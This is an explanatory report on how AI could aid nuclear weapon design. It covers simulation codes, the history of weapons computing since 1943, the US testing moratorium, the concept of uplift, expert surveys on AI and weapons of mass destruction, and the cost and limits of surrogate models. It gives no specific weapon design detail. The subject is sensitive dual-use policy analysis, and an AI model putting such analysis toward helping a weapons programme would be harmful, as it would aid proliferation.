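# AI and the Design of Nuclear Weapons: Simulation, Modelling and Computer Codes

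## What does designing a nuclear weapon involve, and what do computers do in it?

A nuclear weapon is an explosive device that takes its energy from the nuclei of atoms. In a fission weapon, heavy nuclei, of uranium or plutonium, split in a chain reaction. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, adds fusion, in which light nuclei join. Designing a nuclear weapon means working out, before anyone builds it, how its parts and materials will behave in an explosion and whether it will stay inert in an accident. A full-scale test of the whole process would cause a nuclear explosion, so designers rely on calculations. They have used machines for these calculations since 1943, and designers in the United States have worked without test explosions to check their final results since 1992.

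Artificial intelligence adds to the computing that nuclear weapon designers already use. Engineers can use it to approximate slow simulations, to write and run the simulation programs, and to propose shapes for parts. How much this matters depends on what the older computing does and on how much of a weapons programme is computing.

### Where design sits in a weapons programme

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain a chain reaction. It has to design a device, engineer and manufacture the parts, and test them individually and perhaps in a full explosion. It also needs a means of delivery, such as a missile or an aircraft. These stages overlap, because the design has to suit the available material, the skill of the workshops and the space inside the missile, and it has to be revised if a test fails.

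Design is the stage of a nuclear weapons programme that can be done most fully on computers. Producing fissile material, such as uranium or plutonium, requires large industrial plants. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study of AI and weapons of mass destruction funded by the US Defense Department, calls acquiring and processing this material the fundamental challenge of a nuclear programme. Manufacture and testing also depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and that documents do not fully convey.

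Some analysts divide the work differently, which affects how one reads claims about AI. Bajema and Zarka use five stages that also fit chemical and biological weapons: research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. They put weapon design under weaponisation, along with fabrication, assembly and testing, but some of the simulation work falls under research and development. An estimate of how much AI helps "weaponisation" therefore covers much more than design.

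In countries that already have warheads, much present-day design work starts from an existing one, when an ageing component needs replacing or a new part has to work alongside old ones. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the responsible agency, and three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the warheads. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), written by staff of all four organisations, describes a warhead's life in four phases: discovery (of new materials, for instance), design optimisation, manufacturing and certification, and maintenance and surveillance.

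### What a simulation code is

A simulation code, or numerical code, is a program that solves physical equations step by step to predict how a system behaves. The conventional weather model is the everyday example. It divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores a few numbers for each box, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. Equations from physics connect these numbers: air flows from high pressure towards low, and moving air carries heat and moisture with it. From the present values in a box and in its neighbours, the program works out how fast each quantity is changing. Then it moves the clock forward by a short interval, the time step:

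*new value = old value + (rate of change × time step)*

The program does this for every box, and begins again from the new values. After enough rounds it reaches tomorrow afternoon.

Simulating finer detail takes much more computation. If the boxes are ten kilometres wide, a thunderstorm five kilometres across is smaller than a single box, so the modellers have to approximate it with a rule about what storms do on average. Halving the width of the boxes in all three dimensions gives eight times as many boxes. In most such programs the time step has to be halved as well, because the calculation goes wrong if wind or a pressure wave can cross more than about one box in a single step. The total work therefore rises sixteenfold. A grid ten times finer takes ten thousand times as much computation.

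Weapons codes are the same kind of program, but they solve different equations and model a harder subject. Official accounts describe them only in broad terms, as calculations of what materials and components do at extreme scales and speeds. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020), Bill Archer, a former head of the laboratory's simulation programme, says that "the codes model every piece of physics involved in a weapon" and that they are very complicated compared with most scientific codes.

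The codes are also slow. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed NNSA's computing needs and found that the most demanding single calculations would take weeks to months even on an exascale machine, which performs a quintillion operations per second. At that pace a designer cannot repeatedly test and revise an idea, and the National Academies judged that this would remain so at the highest level of detail until the codes ran many times faster. This explains much of the interest in surrogate models, which are fast AI approximations trained on a slow simulation's results.

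### Checking the answer

A simulation can produce wrong results. Verification checks that a code solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that its results match experiments.

For a weather model, verification might mean giving the program a simplified problem with a known exact solution, then confirming that the program's error shrinks at the expected rate as the grid gets finer. Validation means comparing forecasts with readings from thermometers and rain gauges. A program can pass one test and fail the other. It may solve the wrong equations correctly, or a programming mistake may cancel out a bad assumption, so that the results match last month's weather but are badly wrong in the first unusual week. The second failure is worse because the earlier comparison with measurements didn't reveal it.

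The weapons laboratories add a third task, uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how far off an answer might be. The National Academies call all three tasks "of paramount importance" and expect them to matter more as models built from data are used alongside those built from physics.

Weapons codes are validated largely against past nuclear tests. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, scientists simulate a historical test and compare the output with measurements taken at the time. Once the match is good enough, they use the same codes to study the weapon in conditions that differ from the original test, such as after decades of ageing. US designers have had no new full-scale test results for more than thirty years, so they must argue from old tests, smaller experiments and physical reasoning that the codes are still accurate in those conditions.

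### From punched cards to supercomputers

Nuclear weapons design has depended on calculation from the start. When Los Alamos opened in 1943, a "computer" was a person employed to do calculations. Scientists' wives, members of the Women's Army Corps and local civilians did long series of calculations on mechanical desk calculators, some of which took months. Dana Mitchell, the physicist in charge of buying equipment, knew from his time at Columbia University that IBM sold accounting machines that read data from punched cards. The laboratory bought several in September 1943, according to a Manhattan Project history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information.

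A race between the people and the machines followed. The human team kept up for one day according to the OSTI history, and for two according to the physicist Herbert Anderson, whose recollection appears in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). In both accounts, the people eventually tired while the machines kept going. The laboratory's first full calculation of an implosion, the method it was pursuing for the plutonium bomb, took three months. The physicist Richard Feynman then reorganised the work so that several calculations could pass through the machines at once, which cut the time to under three weeks.

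Nicholas Lewis, a historian at the laboratory, writes that numerical methods replaced many live experiments during the war and made it possible to field two different weapon designs in 27 months. He may overstate their contribution, since he works for the laboratory. Still, the first nuclear test, Trinity, bore out the calculations on 16 July 1945.

Electronic machines came next. The ENIAC, built at the University of Pennsylvania, needed 30 seconds for a calculation that took a human computer 20 hours. Its first practical job was to test whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, but the results were largely inconclusive. It also ran the first Monte Carlo calculation, in 1947. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had thought of the method while playing solitaire during an illness. The odds of winning were too hard to calculate, but he could estimate them by dealing a hundred games and counting the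 wins. In the same way, a computer can simulate many particles, choose each one's next move at random according to known probabilities, and average the results. Like other general methods developed for weapons work, the technique is now used elsewhere, including in weather models, engineering and finance.

A 1963 treaty ended US testing in the atmosphere and under water, which again raised the demand for computing. Underground tests cost more, so designers simulated each one first, largely with data from earlier tests, hoping to avoid an expensive failure. They used the results of each test to correct their codes, and used the codes to help design the next test. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Divider, 30 years later* (2022) describes the tests as "confirmation of our ability to predict". *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reports that the United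 States exploded about one warhead a week at the height of the Cold War.

### The end of testing

The cycle of design and testing ended in 1992. On 23 September, the United States detonated a device named Divider under the Nevada desert, its 1,054th nuclear test and its last so far. Less than two weeks later, President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month testing moratorium into law. Jill Hruby, who headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 2022, recalled that year that few people had expected the moratorium to last (Hruby 2022, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider nuclear*).

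The US moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted more through policy than law. The 1992 statute prohibited US underground tests after September 1996 unless another state tested after that date. Several have, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), so the prohibition no longer applies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

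The United States replaced nuclear testing with stockpile stewardship, a programme that maintains warheads by simulation and experiment, without nuclear test explosions. Hruby dates the programme to 1996, and the Congressional Research Service dates it to a presidential directive of 1993. The earlier date fits the rest of the record better, since the laboratories' joint simulation effort for stewardship began in 1995. Scientists re-examine records of old tests, take apart and inspect ageing weapons, and carry out subcritical experiments, which involve no self-sustaining chain reaction and so no nuclear yield. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 of these experiments between the moratorium and August 2025. Scientists use simulation to combine the results, and each year the directors of the three laboratories report to the President and Congress on whether the weapons remain safe and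 reliable.

All this required far bigger computers, because codes that had once guided tests now had to replace them. The laboratories wanted high-resolution, three-dimensional simulations, which took an enormous amount of computation because of the number of grid cells and time steps involved. Los Alamos had reached a billion operations per second by 1990. In 2008 its Roadrunner machine became the first to sustain a million times that speed. Webster and Nicholas, writing for the laboratory in 2022, call the resulting revolution in supercomputing an unexpected benefit of the halt to testing.

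The halt in nuclear testing is less certain to last than it was. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, reports that the United States has accused Russia and China of very small nuclear tests and that President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". The seismic data on the alleged Chinese test, from June 2020, are inconclusive. As of October 2026, when Kimball was writing, the United States had not carried out a test.

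The Congressional Research Service cites a nonproliferation analyst who warns that renewed US testing would free Russia and China to test too, and so to catch up. On this view, the United States has an advantage because it has data from many more tests and much better computational tools. Nuclear test data are also among the most closely guarded data a government holds. In the United States, much of this information is Restricted Data, the legal category for secrets of nuclear weapons design and related matters.

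### Predictive AI, generative AI and agents

A simulation code is a traditional program, in which people write the physics they understand as equations and instruct the computer to solve them. In machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, a training process adjusts a model until its outputs fit a large body of data, without anyone having to supply the rules in advance. The drawback, which Bajema and Zarka stress, is that the quality and relevance of the data usually matter more than the algorithm.

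Predictive AI models are trained on data from one field to forecast, classify or optimise in that field. Examples include surrogate models and programs that flag flaws in X-ray images of machine parts. These tools tend to need carefully prepared data that only a few organisations own. Generative AI produces new text, computer code, images or shapes, and its most familiar form is the large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Large language models cover almost any subject and cost the user little, but they sometimes produce fluent but false statements that take some expertise to notice.

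An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools. Unlike a chatbot that only returns the text of a program, an agent can also run the program, read the error message, correct the mistake and run it again. This makes a considerable difference in simulation work, where much of the labour is preparing runs, fixing what breaks and sorting through output.

These categories overlap. Bajema and Zarka give the example of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, which combines predictive and generative designs. They also describe generative tools as trained on internet data, which is true of chatbots, but engineers can train a shape generator only on simulated parts. A single job can also combine a simulation code with both kinds of AI, as when an agent runs a conventional simulation a thousand times and trains a surrogate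 on the results. General models can also be used in specialist settings. Los Alamos installed an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer and moved the machine to a classified network in August 2025, so that, as Vox reported, a system built for the general public now works alongside some of the country's most sensitive weapons data. When someone says that "AI" helps with weapon design, it is useful to know which kind they mean and what data it had.

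### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is the ability an actor gains from AI beyond what it could do with other available means. If an engineer can finish an analysis in ten days with ordinary software and in four with an AI agent, the uplift is six days, even if the agent did nearly all of the work. When a chatbot explains something that is in every undergraduate textbook, it gives almost no uplift to anyone with access to a library.

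Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" more narrowly, for help that brings novices closer to skills they would otherwise lack. They contrast it with "raising the ceiling", or extending what expert and well-funded actors can already do. The narrow sense took hold in debates about biological weapons, where people worry mostly about amateurs. For nuclear weapons, the wider sense, which includes raising the ceiling, is more useful because the organisations best placed to use AI in design are laboratories that have been designing warheads for decades.

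Three kinds of actor are relevant here. The first is the nine states that have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They have fissile material, working designs and experienced staff, but they differ greatly in how much test data they have for checking their codes. North Korea has carried out six announced tests, while the United States has carried out 1,054. These states can use AI to do faster, or in finer detail, what they can already do.

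A state seeking its first weapon may have capable physicists and decent computers but no tests of its own to validate a code with. It also has to work in secret, which limits whom it can hire and what it can buy. Its needs may be modest, however, because it wants only one device that works. Bajema and Zarka doubt that a proliferator would risk a novel AI-assisted design when tried methods exist. Even if AI could help with design, design may not be the state's main obstacle.

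Non-state groups, especially terrorist organisations, usually lack the plants, the material and the specialists. Bajema and Zarka expect them, like poorer states, to depend on public chatbots and commercial software, whereas a rich state can train its own models on secret data. The public and commercial tools are the most likely to give wrong answers, which these groups and poorer states would be least able to spot. Several of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably in no position to act on the answers.

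Bajema and Zarka also object that the whole discussion dwells on what actors could do and neglects what they want. Few groups have both wanted weapons of mass destruction and had the means to make them, and conventional weapons are easier to get and control. Tests of a computer model can measure uplift in capability, but estimating danger also requires a judgement about intent, which those tests cannot provide.

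## What do surveyed experts say about how much AI helps?

Outsiders cannot measure how much AI speeds up the design of a nuclear weapon, because weapons programmes keep the necessary data secret. Bajema and Zarka found few recorded cases of anyone combining AI with weapons of mass destruction and judged much of the literature speculative, so they asked experts. Their study appears to be the only published one in which a sizeable group of experts answered questions about nuclear weapon design.

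Most of the nuclear specialists who answered thought AI could help with design calculations, provided the user has good data. They expected people who are already skilled and well funded to benefit most. The study gives no figure for how much AI would help.

### How the study worked

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the US Defense Department that works against weapons of mass destruction, paid for the study. Bajema and Zarka concluded that AI's effect on these weapons has so far been evolutionary and that the main barriers are still in place, which is not the alarming result such an agency might welcome. The study's method gives more reason for caution than its funding.

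Bajema and Zarka first read the literature and interviewed specialists to learn where AI might matter. They then wrote a survey of about 150 questions. It covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, from early research to delivery, as well as military planning and disinformation. Some questions used a Likert scale, which asks people how far they agree with a statement, and others asked for written answers. Respondents saw only the sections that suited their expertise and interests, and they could skip any question. The results ran to more than 200 pages. A workshop of people from government, universities and industry then reviewed the findings and outlined what might happen over the next five to ten years, to somewhere between 2030 and 2035.

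Each of the main nuclear questions received 20 to 42 answers, compared with 29 to 53 for the biological questions and 17 to 34 for the chemical ones. Respondents' backgrounds ranged from nuclear engineering to non-proliferation policy and AI, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured experts who advise or support government decision-makers. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, so the answers are a poor guide to what specialists in Russia, China or Pakistan think.

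### What the nuclear specialists thought

Most respondents agreed that predictive AI can aid nuclear weapon design, particularly in simulation, numerical codes and 3D modelling, provided good data is available. That condition is demanding. To train a surrogate model, for instance, an organisation needs a simulation code it already trusts and enough computer time to run it many times.

The experts rated generative AI lower, seeing it as a modest aid, mostly for 3D modelling of components or enrichment equipment. They expected less from it where designs are specialised or classified. Bajema and Zarka write that the basic science of nuclear weapons is public while the critical design details are secret, which helps to explain these lower expectations. The public text used to train a general model includes plenty of the science but, if the secrecy has held, little of the design detail.

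Respondents gave similar answers about manufacturing. They expected 3D printing and robotics to bring incremental gains in making non-nuclear components and some other weapon parts, but doubted that these tools would help much with the most specialised items. They thought AI might help to tune enrichment processes and find faults in them, although the complexity of the work and a shortage of data would limit this. Most also stressed that the need for tacit knowledge and the security around nuclear production limit what AI can do.

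Across all three kinds of weapon (nuclear, biological and chemical), the respondents expected AI to have its largest near-term effect on planning, operational support and disinformation, rather than on design. Bajema and Zarka also expect AI to change nuclear weapons less than the other two kinds.

Besides the survey answers, the report lists possible uses of AI. Those for predictive AI include weighing design trade-offs through simulation, improving the simulations that stand in for physical tests, and forecasting when components will fail. The list has less on nuclear uses of generative AI, mostly searching the scientific literature and proposing shapes for 3D printing. It doesn't show how many respondents thought each use was likely, or how useful they thought it would be.

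Bajema and Zarka sum up the survey by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up work an organisation can already do but doesn't bring weak organisations closer to strong ones. Suppose two teams that design aircraft wings buy the same AI tool. One has twenty years of wind-tunnel measurements and engineers who can recognise a bad result, so it can train the tool on its own records and discard the bad results. The other team has neither, so it gets quick answers that it can't check. Both may work faster, but the gap between them has probably grown.

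The phrase describes who benefits but not how much. A tool would be an accelerator whether it cut a ten-year programme to nine years or to three.

### How much weight the answers can bear

The public report gives no percentages for any of these findings, so "most" could mean anything from just over half to all but one of the people in a group of 20 or 42.

The larger gap is that agreement does not measure how much AI would help, so percentages would not fill it. A respondent who expects AI to save a designer one week and one who expects it to save five years can both agree that it "can aid" design. Agreement from all 42 would show that the idea is uncontroversial among these experts, but it would not provide an estimate of the time saved. To get an estimate, researchers would have to name a task and an actor, then ask each expert how much time AI would save, with a range to show how unsure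 they were.

The numbers are also small. For a random sample, the usual margin of error on a percentage is

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

where *p* is the share who agreed, written as a fraction, and *n* is the number of people who answered. An interval of this width on either side of the result would contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 such samples. With 30 respondents and 60 per cent agreement, the margin is about 17.5 percentage points. The true share among all experts could then be anything from 42 to 78 per cent, so a reader could not be sure that a majority agreed at all. With 20 respondents the margin grows to about 21 points, and with 42 it falls to about 15. Halving it takes four times as many people.

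This formula is meant for large populations, and the world may hold only a few hundred people who understand both weapon design and AI. If there were 200, a sample of 30 would include 15% of them, but the margin would shrink only from 17.5 points to about 16.

The bigger problem is that the sample was not random, so strictly speaking the formula doesn't apply. There is no public register of weapon designers, so Bajema and Zarka had to choose whom to approach, and more responses would not correct any bias in that choice. It is hard to tell which way the answers lean. People who agree to fill in a long survey about AI and weapons may take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. On the other hand, Bajema and Zarka warn that the slow pace of the nuclear field compared with AI can breed "dangerous complacency about AI risks among nuclear experts", the group they were surveying.

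Secrecy also limits what the survey can show, and no sampling method would fix that. The people who know most about weapon design are not allowed to disclose classified details in a survey meant for publication, and many of the people who are free to speak have never done the work. The workshop was not an independent test, because its participants were discussing the survey's findings.

The survey is still decent evidence that informed people find it plausible that AI helps with design calculations, and that they expect data to be the main constraint. They also judge that predictive AI is more useful than generative AI and that data matter a great deal, and readers can check the reasons for these two judgements without trusting the sample.

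### Do advanced nuclear states gain the most or very little?

Bajema and Zarka give two answers about who benefits from AI, and the two are in tension. In the main text, they report that states with strong technical expertise and resources stand to gain the most, especially if they build their own models on secret data. In the appendix on trends from the expert discussions, they write that AI is of "limited use for advanced nuclear states that have already optimised designs". They add that the effect may be greater for countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than for established nuclear powers.

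The claims conflict partly because they differ in scope. The claim about well-resourced states covers every stage of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons work, from research to delivery, while the claim about limited use concerns nuclear design knowledge. A rich state could, for example, gain a great deal from AI in missile guidance and very little in warhead design.

Either an established weapons laboratory or a newcomer could be said to "gain most" from AI, depending on whether one is considering the ability to use it or the need for it. The established laboratory has much more data to train a model on, but it needs AI less than a newcomer does because its warheads already work.

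This does not remove the problem, though, because AI is also of limited use to states without access to classified data, according to the same appendix entry. That leaves few states that would benefit, since they would need both secret design data and designs that still require a lot of work. Some of the smaller nuclear-armed states might qualify, as might a state that had stolen another's files. Bajema and Zarka mention that a developing state could use AI to refine its designs if it acquired a proprietary dataset. But the larger effect predicted for newcomers depends on such a dataset, which most of them would lack.

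The argument about optimised designs is also weaker than it looks, because even an optimal design needs maintenance as it ages. Bajema and Zarka list better stockpile stewardship methods and the digitisation of design and test data among the developments bringing AI into nuclear programmes, and both matter most to states that already have warheads. "Limited use" may be a fair description of AI's value for inventing a new warhead, where an advanced state has little left to discover, but it is much less convincing for maintaining old ones.

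### What other experts have said

No other known expert study from 2025 or 2026 directly covers how much AI helps with weapon design, but two overlap with the subject enough to be useful.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The interviewees include Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore, and Jill Hruby, the former head of NNSA, who both know the weapons laboratories from the inside. They also include people with ties to the organisation, namely its co-chair, its vice-chair and a venture investor who helped to pay for the report. Shaw and colleagues present the result as a range of opinions rather than a consensus.

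On the spread of nuclear weapons, several interviewees were seriously concerned that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to obtain fissile material, especially by enriching uranium in secret. They also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. This agrees with Bajema and Zarka's view that the fundamental obstacle is material rather than design.

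Shaw and colleagues built their interviews around six questions, mainly about whether new technologies make the use of nuclear weapons more likely and what governments should do about it. They expressly left out how AI might give "uplift" to less capable groups seeking a weapon. If hardly anyone brought up design, that may be because nobody asked about it, so the interviews are not evidence that AI does little for design.

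The two studies differ on tacit knowledge. Shaw and colleagues report that AI could make it more accessible and could speed up research by pointing out dead ends. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can record experts' insights and suggest ways to fix a problem, but they insist that it can't replace skill gained through practice. I suspect some of this disagreement is about wording.

Some tacit knowledge is manual skill, such as a machinist's feel for a difficult material, which a language model can't pass on. Some is judgement that experts could write down but never have, such as why a result that looks right is suspect. A model could learn this judgement if someone gave it the experts' notes. Design is done largely on computers, so this kind of help may be more useful there than in manufacturing.

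One interviewee pictured a fully digitised American weapons complex. It would use digital twins (virtual copies of real equipment or processes) to improve the production system as a whole. This is one person's vision and concerns production more than design, but it fits poorly with the idea that advanced nuclear states have little use for AI.

The more recent study, *AI and the Future of National Security*, is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government. An optional section on nuclear weapons was answered by 42 people, as many as answered any nuclear question in Bajema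 and Zarka's survey.

Within that group, 76 per cent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability. Half were concerned about putting AI into the systems that leaders use to command nuclear forces, 21 per cent were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. These figures concern warning, command and deterrence, so they do not support any claim about warhead design. The most relevant question was about partnerships between AI developers and the Energy Department's national laboratories, which respondents expected to have a moderate effect rather than a transformational one. Because the laboratories also do a great deal of work unrelated to weapons, this is at most weak evidence about AI's value in weapons design.

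The written answers offer a closer parallel. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that respondents sharply distinguished traceable, deterministic models, which they might come to trust, from generative ones. One respondent complained that with language models "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out". Bajema and Zarka's experts similarly preferred predictive AI. The need for checking is a stronger objection in a crisis, when leaders may have only minutes, than in design. A designer can spend weeks comparing a model's output with a trusted code or an old experiment, although this still takes skilled people.

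Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their survey has the same sampling problem as Bajema and Zarka's. They recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so they probably reached too many people who already think AI is important. But they published their percentages, which show that opinion on AI in nuclear command was divided, a detail that a phrase such as "respondents were concerned" would have hidden.

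### What may have dated

Bajema and Zarka published in September 2025 after a year's work, so their respondents were judging the tools of 2024 and 2025. Bajema and Zarka describe current AI models as prototypes and warn that their assessment could change quickly.

The low rating of generative AI is probably the most outdated finding. Bajema and Zarka wrote mainly about chatbots and image generators, and described AI agents as something developers were moving towards. By mid-2026, experts were describing agents as working tools. In the cybersecurity section of the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which also had 42 participants, 95 per cent said that agents could already assist experts with analysis, and 82 per cent said that agents could match human experts on specific tasks. Breaking into computer networks is very different from weapons physics, but simulation codes are also software,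 so agents have an obvious use there. "A modest aid" is best read as a judgement of the chatbots and shape generators of 2025.

The finding on predictive AI should last longer because it depends on data. A better algorithm may get more out of a small dataset, but it can't provide access to classified test records or supply measurements that nobody took. The point about fissile material has hardly dated, since producing it still requires physical facilities.

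Tacit knowledge falls somewhere in between. Bajema and Zarka thought robots might eventually take over some hands-on work, and 57 per cent of respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey expected the benefits of AI-driven robotics within ten years.

Bajema and Zarka's conclusions also might not hold for the full five to ten years they set out to cover. They allow for one exception: if general AI models come to match or exceed human knowledge in every field, AI might start to advance science on its own, and weapons programmes would then need less tacit knowledge. They treat this as a possibility beyond the present limits of AI. However, 63 per cent of the respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability across subjects, by 2032, which is within the forecast period.

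Many of these respondents work on AI policy, so they may expect too much of AI. In their written answers, they agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. Bajema and Zarka drew their experts from largely the same community. If the criticism is fair, those experts probably underestimate how much AI helps, especially generative AI.

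## How does predictive AI speed up simulation, and where does it fail?

Predictive AI speeds up design calculations mainly through surrogate models. Once trained, a surrogate can estimate in a fraction of a second what the full simulation takes hours or days to calculate.

To get that speed, engineers first have to run the full simulation many times to produce training examples. Even then, the surrogate may be badly wrong about any case unlike those examples.

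### How engineers build a surrogate

Suppose a company designs wind turbine blades and has a simulation that calculates the greatest stress in a blade. Its inputs are the blade's length, thickness and twist, and the wind speed. Each run takes hours, and the engineers want to compare many thousands of blades.

They first choose a range for each input and run the full simulation on combinations scattered across those ranges. Every run gives them one example, made up of four inputs and the resulting stress. They use most of the examples to train a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values. The training process compares the network's prediction for each example with the simulation's result, then adjusts the values to reduce the difference. In symbols, it looks for the values *w* that minimise

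*error(w) = average of (f(x) − g(x, w))²*

where *x* stands for the inputs, *f(x)* is the simulation's result and *g(x, w)* is the network's prediction.

The engineers hold back some examples from training and use them to test the network. If its predictions for these are accurate, they can use it to assess as many new blades as they like. They then run the full simulation on the few best candidates, in case the network's predictions are wrong.

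The network never solves the equations for stress. In *UCSB, Lawrence Livermore collaborate to accelerate fusion plasma simulations with AI* (Masuda, 2026), Haewon Jeong, an engineer who builds surrogates for fusion research, says the idea is "to bypass the need for solving partial differential equations", which describe change across space and time.

Four inputs are easy to cover, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as inputs are added. Eight inputs with ten values each give 100 million combinations. Three values each still give 6,561, and may miss a sudden change between them. Engineers therefore spread their runs thinly and often add more where the surrogate is inaccurate.

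A surrogate can also replace just one slow part of a simulation, leaving the conventional code to do the rest. Jeong's project, which Lawrence Livermore is funding with $536,000 a year for three years, uses a surrogate to calculate how atoms behave in very hot plasma. This approach keeps more of the original physics than replacing the whole simulation, but it saves less time. If the slow part takes up 80 per cent of a run, even an instantaneous replacement makes the whole run only five times faster.

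### What a thousandfold speed-up saves

The best-known official figure comes from the NNSA's 2023 strategy, in which Ahrens and colleagues report surrogates "up to three orders of magnitude faster" (a thousand times) than direct simulation, with limited loss of accuracy. This was the best case, and the strategy does not name the simulations or quantify the lost accuracy. The figure also describes early exploratory projects, so it shows what the laboratories had achieved by 2023 and is not a guide to what they can do now.

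Much larger ratios were already possible for some tasks. *Key challenges in adapting data-driven approaches to modeling of inertial fusion concepts*, a 2022 white paper by Lewis, Knapp and Beckwith at Sandia, describes a fusion simulation that takes 10 to 100 processor hours per run. Its surrogate takes less than a millisecond on a laptop, tens of millions of times faster. But this surrogate predicts only a few quantities that an experiment could measure, and leaves out how the plasma develops over time. A surrogate that reproduces a whole changing temperature field has far more to calculate, so a speed-up means little unless one knows what the surrogate predicts.

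These ratios also leave out the cost of training. Imagine a simulation that takes 10 hours and a surrogate that takes 36 seconds, or a hundredth of an hour. The surrogate is a thousand times faster, as in the NNSA's best case. An engineer wants to screen 100,000 options:

| Method | Full simulation runs | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate every option | 100,000 | 1,000,000 hours |
| Surrogate with 1,000 training runs | 1,000 | 11,000 hours |
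| Surrogate with 10,000 training runs | 10,000 | 101,000 hours |
| Surrogate with 100,000 training runs | 100,000 | 1,001,000 hours |

With 10,000 training runs, the engineer spends 100,000 hours on training examples and 1,000 hours on queries, so the thousandfold speed-up shrinks to about tenfold. With 100,000 training runs, the surrogate saves nothing. (The table leaves out the time to train the network itself, which is usually small by comparison, and the final checks. Checking 100 finalists would add another 1,000 hours.)

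Even if the surrogate answered instantly, the total in the third row would fall only from 101,000 hours to 100,000. The speedup can't exceed the number of options divided by the number of training runs, so engineers gain much more by training on fewer examples. Ahrens and colleagues say that training usually requires tens of thousands to millions of examples.

Engineers can also save computing time by reusing a surrogate. Ten screenings of 100,000 options each would take 10 million hours by direct simulation but only 110,000 with the surrogate from the third row, a saving of about 91 times. The surrogate also saves the designer's own time, which total computing time doesn't measure. Computers can produce the training runs in parallel, perhaps over several weeks, and afterwards the designer waits 36 seconds for an answer instead of 10 hours. This makes it practical to try an idea, look at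 the result and try another.

The example uses 10,000 full runs, which is impractical for the most detailed weapons simulations. At a month each, 10,000 runs in succession would take more than 800 years. Engineers who want a surrogate for such a simulation have to train it largely on faster, cruder simulations, and the surrogate will share their defects.

Some recent progress has been in training surrogates faster. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) describes surrogates for the forces between atoms, which physicists need to predict how a material behaves. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but take so long that researchers could simulate only tiny samples for very short times. Danny Perez and his team used these calculations to train networks. On the Venado supercomputer, they ran tens of thousands of the calculations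 a day and could produce a new model within 24 hours. Without Venado, the calculations for each model would have taken weeks.

The Los Alamos figure measures how quickly researchers can build a surrogate, while the NNSA figure measures how quickly a finished surrogate runs, so the two cannot show a trend. Perez's examples are materials for fusion reactors and other extreme conditions. The laboratory does not say how much time such models save in weapons work.

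### Building in physics and estimating the error

An ordinary neural network has no built-in knowledge of physical laws. If trained on examples of water flowing through a pipe junction, it might predict that 10 litres a second flow in and 10.3 flow out. The prediction is close to the data, but the extra 0.3 litres a second has no source. *From Pixel Understanding to Semantic Insight*, a review of AI for sensor systems, calls such results "statistically plausible but physically inadmissible".

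Physics-informed learning is a family of methods for preventing this. In the commonest version, engineers add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

*total error = mismatch with the examples + λ × violation of the physical law*

The number λ sets how much the law counts compared with the examples. For the junction, the violation is the difference between the water going in and the water coming out. A penalty only discourages violations, so engineers sometimes build the law into the network's structure instead. They could have the network predict all but one of the flows and calculate the last by subtraction, so the flows would always balance.

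Making a model obey a physical law rules out some wrong answers but leaves many others. For example, a weather model can conserve water and still predict rain in the wrong county. Ahrens and colleagues expect physics-informed models to help with learning from limited data and to make AI more trustworthy. Lewis and colleagues think the constraints may make a model easier to interpret and better at extrapolating, but they doubt that anyone has shown a significant gain in accuracy.

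A common way to estimate how far off a prediction might be is to train perhaps twenty networks on the same examples, each from a different random starting point, and compare their answers. The answers are usually close where examples are plentiful and tend to diverge where they are scarce, so the spread serves as a rough error bar. Engineers can then run more full simulations where the answers differ most, which improves the surrogate faster than adding runs at random.

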